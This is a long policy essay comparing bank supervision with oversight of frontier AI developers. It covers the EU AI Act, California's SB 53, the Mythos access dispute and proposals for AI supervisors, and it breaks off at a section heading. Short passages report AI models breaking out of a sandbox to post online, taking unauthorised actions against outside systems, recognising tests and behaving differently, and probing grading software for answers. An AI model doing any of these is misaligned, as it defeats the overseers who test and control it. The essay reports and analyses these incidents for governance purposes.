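The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for general-purpose models. The office can order a developer to hand over documents, including the results of its own tests. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties have applied only since August 2, 2026, so there is hardly any record of how the Commission uses its powers.

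Most of the large Western developers have also signed the Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, they send the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models, normally by the time they release the model. The public gets at most a summary. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

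Under the secrecy rules in Article 78 of the Act, officials must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete data they no longer need. The Commission may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality, a condition similar to the equivalence test for bank supervisors. Unlike the EU's banking directive, the article does not say that officials may disclose totals in which no firm is identifiable, so it is less clear what the AI Office could publish about the industry as a whole.

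A bigger weakness is that the Act covers only models that developers place on the EU market. If a developer keeps its best model for its own staff, or offers it only to American companies, the AI Office may struggle to show that it has any right to see the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that are never released outside the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

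The developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to read the full assessment or test the model. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on them. Few developers are large enough to fall under all of the law's duties, so readers may be able to work out which companies were involved. For example, if the report counts two model thefts and one company has already admitted to one of them, only a handful of companies could be involved in the other.

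American courts and consumer protection officials can also compel a developer to produce documents. But they normally do so for one lawsuit or investigation at a time, so this power is of little use for collecting comparable evidence from every developer every year.

### What developers agree to show

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested dozens of models, some before release. No law entitles it to this access, which developers give by agreement and could withdraw. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how capabilities changed across more than 30 models instead of ranking the developers, much as the IMF writes "Bank A" instead of a bank's name.

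The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also works by agreement. On June 2, 2026, an executive order asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The administration had reportedly considered a 90-day period until lobbyists objected.

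### What the panels may ask for

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report based on existing research. They can ask developers for unpublished results, but developers don't have to answer. The International AI Safety Report can't require developers to share results either. Developers' staff have commented on its drafts, which helps catch mistakes, but neither the Panel nor the Report appears to have received a developer's confidential test results.

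Both panels' 2026 reports acknowledge that evidence is missing. The International AI Safety Report also says that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them. Access alone would not solve this problem, because even a complete file of test results could understate what a model does in ordinary use.

The AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. If the experts need a developer's documents for their work, they can ask the Commission to demand them, and the Commission may do so if it finds the request necessary and proportionate.

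Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model only inside the company and has written a 200-page assessment of its risks. The table shows who could see what.

| Who | What they could see | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Possibly the whole assessment and the model | AI Act, if it applies to an internal model |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer's summary | SB 53 |
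| British and American testing institutes | Whatever the developer shows them | Voluntary agreement |
| UN panel and International AI Safety Report | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers or publishes it | No right of access |

### A meeting at the Treasury

On April 7, 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. Under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave around 40 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could find and fix such flaws before criminals had similar tools.

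The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. The heads of Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were invited, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many bank executives were already in Washington for a lobby group's meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the bank that already had the model, could not attend. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence signalled a concern about systemic risk rather than the administration's separate quarrel with Anthropic. The public learned of the meeting from the press, and White House adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed it on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model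 Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

This was a private warning like those the IMF and the FSB give to ministers, but even less of it was documented. In Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Ovais Rehman Shah writes that the officials issued no statement and left no written record. If hackers break into one of the five banks, its shareholders might sue the directors for ignoring a warning from the country's most senior financial officials, and neither side would have a document showing what the officials said. Shah wants the agencies to send each bank a confidential written summary, which the bank would have to pass to its board's risk committee.

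Officials might reasonably object that they speak more freely when nobody takes notes. Shah relies on the bank examination privilege to keep the summary out of court, but that privilege does not protect purely factual material, and a summary of what a model can do would be largely factual. Still, the chief executives will remember the meeting, and without a written summary a court would have to rely on their memories.

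### Regulators without the model

Other countries' authorities had to assess the danger with much less information. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks and financial firms that Friday. The following week, officials discussed Mythos at length at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Washington, and representatives of the FSB's members discussed it at their own meeting. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB committee that monitors risks. He said the FSB would collect and share what its members knew "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal.

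Pooling works well when each member has different information, as the ten banks did about their loans to one hedge fund. Here most members probably had the same public announcements to go on. The Americans knew more because Anthropic had briefed them before the launch, so the value of the exercise depended largely on how much they shared.

Palyekar and Parashuraman, citing the Financial Times, reported on May 18 that Anthropic would brief finance ministries and central banks at the request of Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair. Officials who can order a bank to open its books had to ask Anthropic for a briefing. A briefing can describe a model's capabilities, but it does not let officials try the model on their own banks' software.

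European supervisors therefore pressed for access to the model itself. Joachim Nagel, the president of the Bundesbank, argued that all relevant institutions should have it, partly to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, told Becker of Reuters that European authorities should ask Anthropic or the American government for access. By mid-May, large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found in their systems. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, said that euro area banks' lack of access made the threat more serious but was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

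The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and Anthropic agreed to hold back. A sensible argument for limiting access is that every additional user creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse the model. But the limit left foreign banks exposed to attacks that similar models might soon make possible.

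European banks did get some protection from the American repairs, because when a software company fixes a flaw that Mythos found in an operating system, every customer can install the patch. The repairs did nothing for flaws in software that a European bank had written for itself. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to test and install a patch, and attackers used to need 45 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The bank had 15 days to spare, but if AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, it is exposed for 25. *When machines attack*, a paper published by the BIS, predicts that having less time to patch will make banks considerably more likely to suffer a break-in. But at a meeting on June 1, the FSB's members warned that rushed or badly executed patching could add to the problem (FSB, 2026).

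### Access that lasted a few days

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department blocked all foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban also covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in response. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, went on sale worldwide the next day, and Anthropic began discussing with the government how to give foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

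The ban worked rather like the blocking statutes that kept derivatives data within national borders. If the AI Office had ordered Anthropic in mid-June to let it test Mythos 5, Anthropic could not have obeyed both the order and the ban. Chatham House points out that such restrictions also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, and argues that this weakens the evidence allies would need in a shared crisis. The American government had reasons for caution, including fear that China would obtain the technology, but it changed its policy three times in less than three weeks, which no foreign supervisor could have planned around.

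The ECB fell back on its existing powers and, on July 7, told the banks it supervises to submit plans by October 31 for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, according to MLex's *Big banks should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31* (2026). The ECB should learn a good deal from the plans about how well banks can defend themselves, but it is unlikely to learn much about the models.

### Bailey's letters and the plans for 2027

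At the end of August, Bailey warned about AI, stretched markets and rising leverage in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He considered cyberattacks the most immediate danger from frontier models, especially because many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) says banks should be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", or empty machines. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) compares this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register. In that scenario, attackers overwrite the data behind the financial system, restoring it could take years, and customers who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money.

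Bailey also noted that many countries lack safeguards on how developers build and release advanced models, and called safe release "on a global basis" a priority. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes his concern that differences between countries' laws and defences "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". But the FSB's members regulate banks and markets, not AI developers, and the FSB promised only to look for steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026).

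His October letter, ahead of a G20 meeting on October 15, was more practical. It introduced the FSB's final report on how financial firms should adopt AI, and *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that safe adoption will stay on the FSB's agenda next year. The FSB's report recommends 12 practices, according to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. They include assessing each use of AI separately, keeping humans in charge and managing dependence on outside AI suppliers. A bank that follows them will ask its supplier harder questions, but the supplier isn't accountable to the FSB.

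The FSB's members met in Basel in November and agreed that advanced models had increased the risks to the financial system. They made AI one of their priorities for 2027, along with stablecoins, non-banks and cross-border payments. They discussed filling data gaps and sharing information between supervisors for non-banks, while their discussion of AI covered keeping systems running through an attack, the use of AI in fraud, and whether to update the FSB's earlier work. According to 日本時事新聞, the final work programme is due in early 2027. It could still include a regular collection of evidence about frontier models, but the account of the November meeting gives no sign of this.

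### When a developer lets investigators in

According to Martin, Bailey's August letter followed cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute in which AI models took unauthorised action against outside systems. Investigators outside government need the tester's records to learn how such an incident happened, but they generally have no legal right to them. They therefore depend on the tester's cooperation and can't easily tell whether the records are complete.

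Such access can come with conditions. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it signed a non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed these conditions itself and said it had not accepted such an approval requirement for its other published reports.

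If a developer's model has attacked another company, the developer can benefit from a credible outside account of the incident, because the victim may go public anyway. The developer has much less reason to invite investigators in when it finds a similar problem in a model nobody else has seen.

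## Where the comparison with finance holds and where it fails

Proposals for overseeing frontier developers often borrow from finance, but they draw on different models. Some would give public officials the powers of a bank supervisor. Others would copy the Basel capital rules, or FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. An objection to one of these models may not apply to the others.

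### A bank examiner for AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise developers much as they supervise banks. Supervision, as he describes it, combines the power to gather non-public information with the discretion to act on it. By law, companies would have to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

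His main argument is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, and a detailed rule written today could soon be useless. Supervisors can learn about the technology while imposing little on the companies, then tighten requirements quickly if the evidence points to greater risk. They would also see the models that developers use only internally, which most governments have no right to examine. Companies would have a reason to volunteer information, because those that are open with their supervisor can hope for lighter treatment.

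In his academic article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills concedes that supervision has several dangers. Supervisors may become too deferential to companies that pay far higher salaries than the government does. They may use their discretion arbitrarily, or so vigorously that they block useful products, and companies may not know how to comply. The supervisor's remit may expand until it neglects the worst risks, and its files will attract hackers. Wills would therefore allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal is important enough to justify the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could actually work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the most doubtful, because it depends on whether supervisors can recognise a dangerous model.

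Two professors at the Wharton business school have also called bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the leading AI labs. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes them and objects that supervisors missed the bank failures of 2023 and that the government can't keep secrets. The theft of the OCC's emails supports the second objection. The first is only partly right, at least for Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors found the weaknesses but were slow to act on them. That delay still weakens Wills's case, since acting on findings is half of what he wants supervisors to do.

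One reason for such failures may be that nobody has told supervisors how safe a bank should be. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, notes that Congress has never specified this, so people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervision. A supervisor of AI would have the same problem. If it expected blame for every accident and no credit for useful products, it would probably become too strict. If the politicians it answered to mainly wanted to win a race with China, it might become too lenient.

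### Basel rules for models

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, is more concerned with the AI equivalent of the ten banks and one hedge fund, a danger that builds up across several developers and that nobody examining only one of them would notice. He would begin with the models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable.

In his reporting system, a developer's own tester, an outside researcher, a government evaluator or anyone else who finds a problem sends a structured report to a government coordinator. The problem might be a dangerous capability, a sign that a model is evading human control, a theft or a hidden flaw from training. The coordinator ranks the report by severity and passes it to a group of specialists, who have agreed in advance what to do, such as cutting the model off from the network. Suppose two developers report in the same month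 that the same trick defeats their models' safeguards. Each knows only about the fault in its own model, but the coordinator can see that the trick may work on everyone's models and can warn the other developers.

The second part of his plan translates six mechanisms from finance.

| In finance | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital requirements that rise with risk | More testing, more independent audits and tighter controls for riskier models |
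| Stricter rules for global systemically important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers |
| Capital buffers that rise in a credit boom | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
| Pillar 3 disclosure | Published figures on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
| Plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
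| Technical expertise at central banks | A government unit that can check developers' claims |

Developers could write shutdown plans and publish incident counts now. Capital requirements are much harder to copy because they depend on a numerical measure of each model's risk. Mehta proposes three such measures. One is a score for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Another is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. He provisionally counts an hour with full access to the model's internals as five times an hour with ordinary customer access.

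The third, Effective Compute-at-Risk, plays the part of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. A model with C of 100, A of 0.8 and R of 0.5 scores 40. If the developer confines it to a closed test environment (a sandbox) and R falls to 0.01, its score falls to 0.8.

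That low score is only as reliable as the sandbox. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding flaws in its sandbox, then used them to post a result on a public website. Mehta anticipates this by setting a small minimum for R in highly capable models. The incident suggests the minimum shouldn't be very small.

A less obvious problem is that A and R are relative. If every model in the industry became able to work unaided for twice as long, the model in the example would still have an A of 0.8, and its score would stay at 40 unless its computing power also changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but this could hide the kind of shared build-up he wants to detect. He partly compensates by also tracking benchmark results and how many models cross preset danger thresholds.

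He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market that continuously reprices a developer's risk and no lender of last resort. Its capabilities also change in weeks or months, while a credit cycle lasts several years. He accepts that his scores could have "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank ratios work, so he proposes treating them as estimates and testing them in a pilot. A pilot could show whether two evaluators give the same model the same score, but it would take much longer to show that the score predicts harm.

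### Paying your own examiner

The form of financial oversight that has the most industry support as a model for AI is also the weakest. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Developers would fund it and would at first voluntarily share their models with it up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, developers could be required to pass them before selling a model in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the body running within months. In September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

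The plan has two attractions. Industry money could pay for scarce experts and computing power, and a rule that binds every developer stops careful ones from losing business to careless ones. Lawfare makes the second argument and notes that American finance has used such bodies, under federal supervision, for nearly a century.

Self-regulatory bodies such as FINRA have a mixed record. FINRA can label a brokerage "restricted" to warn investors away. According to Kahn, a consulting firm found that FINRA labelled no brokerages in the first year it had this power, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* reports that brokerages paid FINRA $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, more than half of its operating revenue. It also cites a law professor, Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctions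 against investment bankers. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts a limited role for self-regulatory bodies in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, but argues that they can never be the whole system. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees the opposite danger in how the Securities and Exchange Commission gradually went from keeping its power over FINRA in reserve to controlling FINRA's rules and decisions. Cato considers some of this control justified, because a broker that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business. A private AI body with the power to keep models off the market would probably come under similar government control.

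Industry funding does not by itself make a supervisor ineffective. Banks pay for the OCC too, but the law sets the terms, and a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding. Banks could sometimes change supervisors, however. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a supervisor with a reputation for leniency, and Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis. The yearly fee therefore matters less than whether an AI developer can leave. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator...*, compare the proposed body with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. They want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that neither can be "quietly withdrawn".

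### What finance started with and what it built

These proposals all assume conditions that finance has today. Finance had a few of them from the beginning and built the rest, often over decades.

| Condition | In finance | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | US national banks from the 1860s; British banks by statute only from 1979 | Missing in most countries, but legislatures can grant it |
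| Common unit of measurement | Built: the Basel Committee began in 1974 and agreed a capital ratio in 1988 | Missing; part of it may be impossible |
| Few firms | Never; the FSB first listed the most important banks in 2011 | Present for now |
| Slow change | Mostly present from the start | Fails |
| Leaks do limited harm | Only partly true; runs remain possible despite deposit insurance | Better for bad test results, much worse for stolen models and dangerous methods |
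| States willing to cooperate | A group of rich countries from 1974; China joined the Basel Committee in 2009 | Incomplete among allies; fails between rivals for the most sensitive evidence |
| A rescuer | Built: in the US, a central bank in 1913 and federal deposit insurance in 1933 | Fails once a dangerous model is loose |

Mehta says that banking needed decades of reporting before anyone could measure how the largest banks were connected, which is true if one counts from the first bank reports. But the BIS Hub began collecting data on the largest banks' exposures to one another less than five years after Lehman failed, because home supervisors already had the power to demand it. Building national supervision was the slow part, and governments could do that faster for a handful of AI developers than they did for thousands of banks.

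### Legal power and the number of firms

*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) compares today's AI industry with the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s. But banks were already more regulated then than AI is now, since federal examiners had been inspecting national banks for about 70 years. Those banks had accepted examination in exchange for a charter and the right to issue banknotes. AI developers don't need a charter, so a legislature would have to create a similar exchange, as Wills's ban on unsupervised training would do.

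Nothing about AI prevents a law from giving examiners the power to demand documents. The EU has already passed such a law, although its reach over models that stay inside a company is uncertain. The ability to use the power is harder to legislate, and an examiner who can demand any document but doesn't know which one to ask for will mostly see what the developer wants to show. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, argues that existing government systems can neither detect the main risks nor judge whether developers' safeguards are adequate, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The director of CAISI, the American testing center, left in July 2026 after about three months in the job.

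Because there are few AI developers, a supervisor could examine each one as closely as the American authorities examined banks in 2009, when they used more than 150 people to test 19 of them. But combining data from five developers into one total hides each company's figures much less well than combining data from 500 banks. And if three of the five developers would hire the supervisor's staff at several times their salary, the staff have a reason not to offend those companies.

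The number of companies to supervise may not stay small. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the values that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can run it. Supervising a few companies would then miss many of the people who could misuse the technology.

### Measuring without a balance sheet

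If a bank reports assets of 100, debts of 90 and capital of 14, at least one of those figures must be wrong. An auditor can count the cash, write to depositors and check whether borrowers are paying. If an AI developer reports that its model resisted 70 of 100 attempts to get dangerous advice, there is no other figure that the 70 has to match. A second team with better attacks might find that the model resisted only 50, and both teams could be reporting honestly.

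Even in finance, measurements of risk can be inconsistent. In the American study of Basel II, several banks assigned very different amounts of capital to the same loans. But supervisors can check and correct a bank's estimates once they see which loans are repaid. Nobody can do this yet for the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the data would have to come from actual catastrophes. Smaller incidents can still show that a developer's assessment was wrong, such as when a model escapes a sandbox that the developer rated as secure.

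AI evaluation also has a problem that banking does not, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. A bank's managers can dress up their accounts for an examiner, but a loan does not become safer because someone is inspecting it. OpenAI found that one model, asked to solve a problem, had looked for a way into the grading software to see other models' answers. Such behaviour weakens one of the main protections in bank supervision, the threat of prison for false reports, because a developer can honestly file a report that is wrong if a model hides an ability without any employee intending it.

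Auditing the company avoids some of this. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has proposed listing standards that would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An auditor can establish whether a company followed its policy, but it is currently much harder to establish whether the policy makes the model safe.

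The missing unit weakens Mehta's plan more than Wills's. American examiners read loan files and questioned bankers for more than a century before the Basel Committee agreed on a ratio. They sometimes did it badly, but they didn't need a formula to notice that a bank had lent too much to its own directors. An AI supervisor could similarly notice that a developer had ignored its own testers, though it could not say with much confidence that one company's model was twice as dangerous as another's.

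### When the evidence goes stale

The Basel Committee's monitoring report of September 2026 used data from December 2025. That nine-month delay is tolerable because bank capital normally changes slowly. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities double every few weeks to every few quarters. If they double every three months, a report with the same delay would describe models with an eighth of the current capability.

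Financial regulators can move faster when they have to. The American stress test of 2009 took about three months from announcement to results. AI tests can be faster still, because an evaluator can run a model thousands of times in a day, while a bank supervisor must wait years to see how a loan turns out. The pace of AI development therefore doesn't rule out supervision, but it is too fast for an approach like the Data Gaps Initiative, in which countries spent years agreeing on definitions before they collected much data.

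In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. This suits a fast-moving field, since a law about a company's testing and security need not change whenever the company trains a new model. Nguyen and her co-authors, starting from the problem of measurement, would similarly certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one date soon means little. But good processes are weaker evidence than good results. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, made a test easier when the bank kept failing it.

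### What a leak does

News of a bank's problems can start a run, but most bad news about an AI model does not make the danger worse. If an assessor reports that a model gave dangerous help in 8 of 100 attempts, the developer may lose customers, but the model is no more dangerous than before. The case for publishing a named company's poor results is therefore stronger in AI than in banking.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the details. The same assessor's file would contain the eight attempts that worked, and publishing those could teach others to repeat them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was "itself a national security asset", whereas a frontier AI evaluator would do so quickly. For example, a list of the software flaws that Mythos found would have shown attackers how to break into systems until someone fixed the flaws.

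Some of this information becomes less sensitive over time. A software flaw is of little use to an attacker once most users have installed a patch, much as an old price list is of little use to a bank's competitor. But instructions for making a weapon may be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, so the EU court's presumption that business secrets expire after five years would be a poor guide to how long they should stay confidential.

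A stolen model is worse still, because the thieves can run it, copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can take it back. The OCC's email breach does not appear to have caused a bank run, but a supervisor that stored every developer's weights could not count on a breach doing so little harm. It has little reason to store them, though. Bank supervisors need to pool files to find out how much a hedge fund owes ten banks in total, but assessing AI models doesn't require combining their weights. Examiners can test a model on the developer's own computers and take away only the results, though they then have to verify that they were given the right model.

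### Rivals

Governments have often hidden bad news about their banks from one another, mostly to protect depositors, taxpayers or their own reputations, and seldom because the information would help a foreign army. With frontier AI, however, an assessment result that one government sees as a safety warning can be a military secret to another.

Even after half a century of cooperation in finance, rivals share rules more readily than data about named firms. China has helped write the Basel Committee's standards since 2009, but its state banks are probably the main gap in the BIS Hub's data. Common standards for testing AI therefore seem achievable between rivals, but a shared file of weaknesses in their most capable models does not.

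Control over access to a large market gives a country some leverage over foreign companies. Hassabis's body could require tests of any model that a foreign company wants to sell in the United States, much as American authorities can set conditions for a foreign bank's New York branch. Kahn notes that this would not reach a model that a government builds for its own army, because such a model doesn't need American customers. Nguyen and her co-authors also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an American body funded by American companies as an international arbiter. That problem looks solvable, since they suggest reserving seats for allied governments, which would make it harder for one country's industry to control the body's verdicts. Mehta thinks that agreement among the US, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to discourage developers from moving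 to wherever the rules are weakest.

### No Treasury behind the test

An honest assessment is much easier to publish when someone can fix the problems it reveals. Treasury money backed the American supervisors' stress test in 2009, but European supervisors had no such backing for theirs in 2010.

There may be no remedy once other people have copies of an AI model. A central bank can lend a bank as much as it needs within hours, but Mehta notes that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned system that has begun to spread. More time and money won't change this the way the creation of the Federal Reserve changed banking. Governments can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but they can prepare to limit the damage, for example by making hospitals and power grids harder to attack.

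Before release, the remedy is to wait. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public while selected companies repaired their software, and OpenAI paused the use of its sandbox-breaking model while it developed new safeguards. Waiting needs no public money, but the developer loses sales and, if a competitor does not wait, its lead. A government that regards the developer as a national champion bears some of that loss too. An assessor that answers to this government would, much like the European supervisors of 2010, have a strong reason to choose a test that the model will pass.

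## How an AI assessment could follow the same steps

An AI panel that uses only published research will always lag behind the developers. Experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) and an Oxford institute noted that scientific rigour calls for peer-reviewed research, but that using only such research rules out the most current information, which developers keep private.

The six steps below illustrate how a panel could use some of that information. They are based on the practices of financial authorities and do not describe an existing scheme. Suppose the panel wants to know how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) take serious actions that nobody authorised, and five frontier developers have the records.

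### 1. Decide who can demand the records

Either national bodies demand the records and pass results to the panel, or the panel gets legal powers of its own.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries, not companies, and that each country's regulator oversee its own developers. The regulator would act as a "firewall" for technical secrets, because anyone who inspects a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety will probably learn about its algorithms and training methods, and could take that knowledge abroad. The BIS hub divides work between national and international bodies in a similar way.

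The drawback is that the panel then relies on bodies whose independence it can't guarantee. Staff at the American testing center, which is officially independent, are reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A panel that got its American results from the center would struggle to tell whether officials had softened them. It should be suspicious if bad results arrive later than good ones.

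A panel with its own powers could hold all five developers to one standard, but creating it would probably require a treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, partly because states fear that inspectors will expose their secrets to adversaries. The UN panel would be poorly suited to hold such powers at present. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel's founding resolution doesn't explain how to set its rules of procedure, and four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. A developer could reasonably refuse to send its incident records to a competitor's employee.

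Trager and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which the international body inspects companies if their home government asks it to, and that government keeps the power to punish them. This would suit a small country that can't afford its own inspectors, but the United States seems unlikely to ask for inspections.

Developers can also invite assessors in without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to bank supervisors. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get "employee-like access". Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has only authority that the company can revoke. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz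 (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they provide less access than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

Inviting volunteers is still a quick way to run a pilot, as the Office of Financial Research did with nine dealers. This approach has failed if an assessor loses access after an unwelcome finding. In the rest of the example, national bodies hold the power.

### 2. List the missing evidence

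The panel could draw up a broad list of what it doesn't know, or start with one question. A broad list reduces the risk that everyone studies last year's problem and misses the next one. A single question requires less confidential data and produces an answer sooner.

The UN panel's schedule is a reason to keep to the single question. Its first report covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and its next annual report is meant to inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That is too soon to collect confidential evidence on all seven. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends that assessors cover at least three areas: how developers monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Unauthorised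 actions are relevant to all three.

Assessors who have already been inside a company can help write the list. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. If national bodies made such a table for every developer, the panel could see which kinds of evidence exist at every developer and which exist at only one. Some entries would have to stay vague, because METR found that some evidence was hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

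The list will have failed if it gets longer every year and nobody closes any of its gaps. To prevent this, the panel could name a body responsible for closing each gap and set a deadline.

### 3. Agree on a common template

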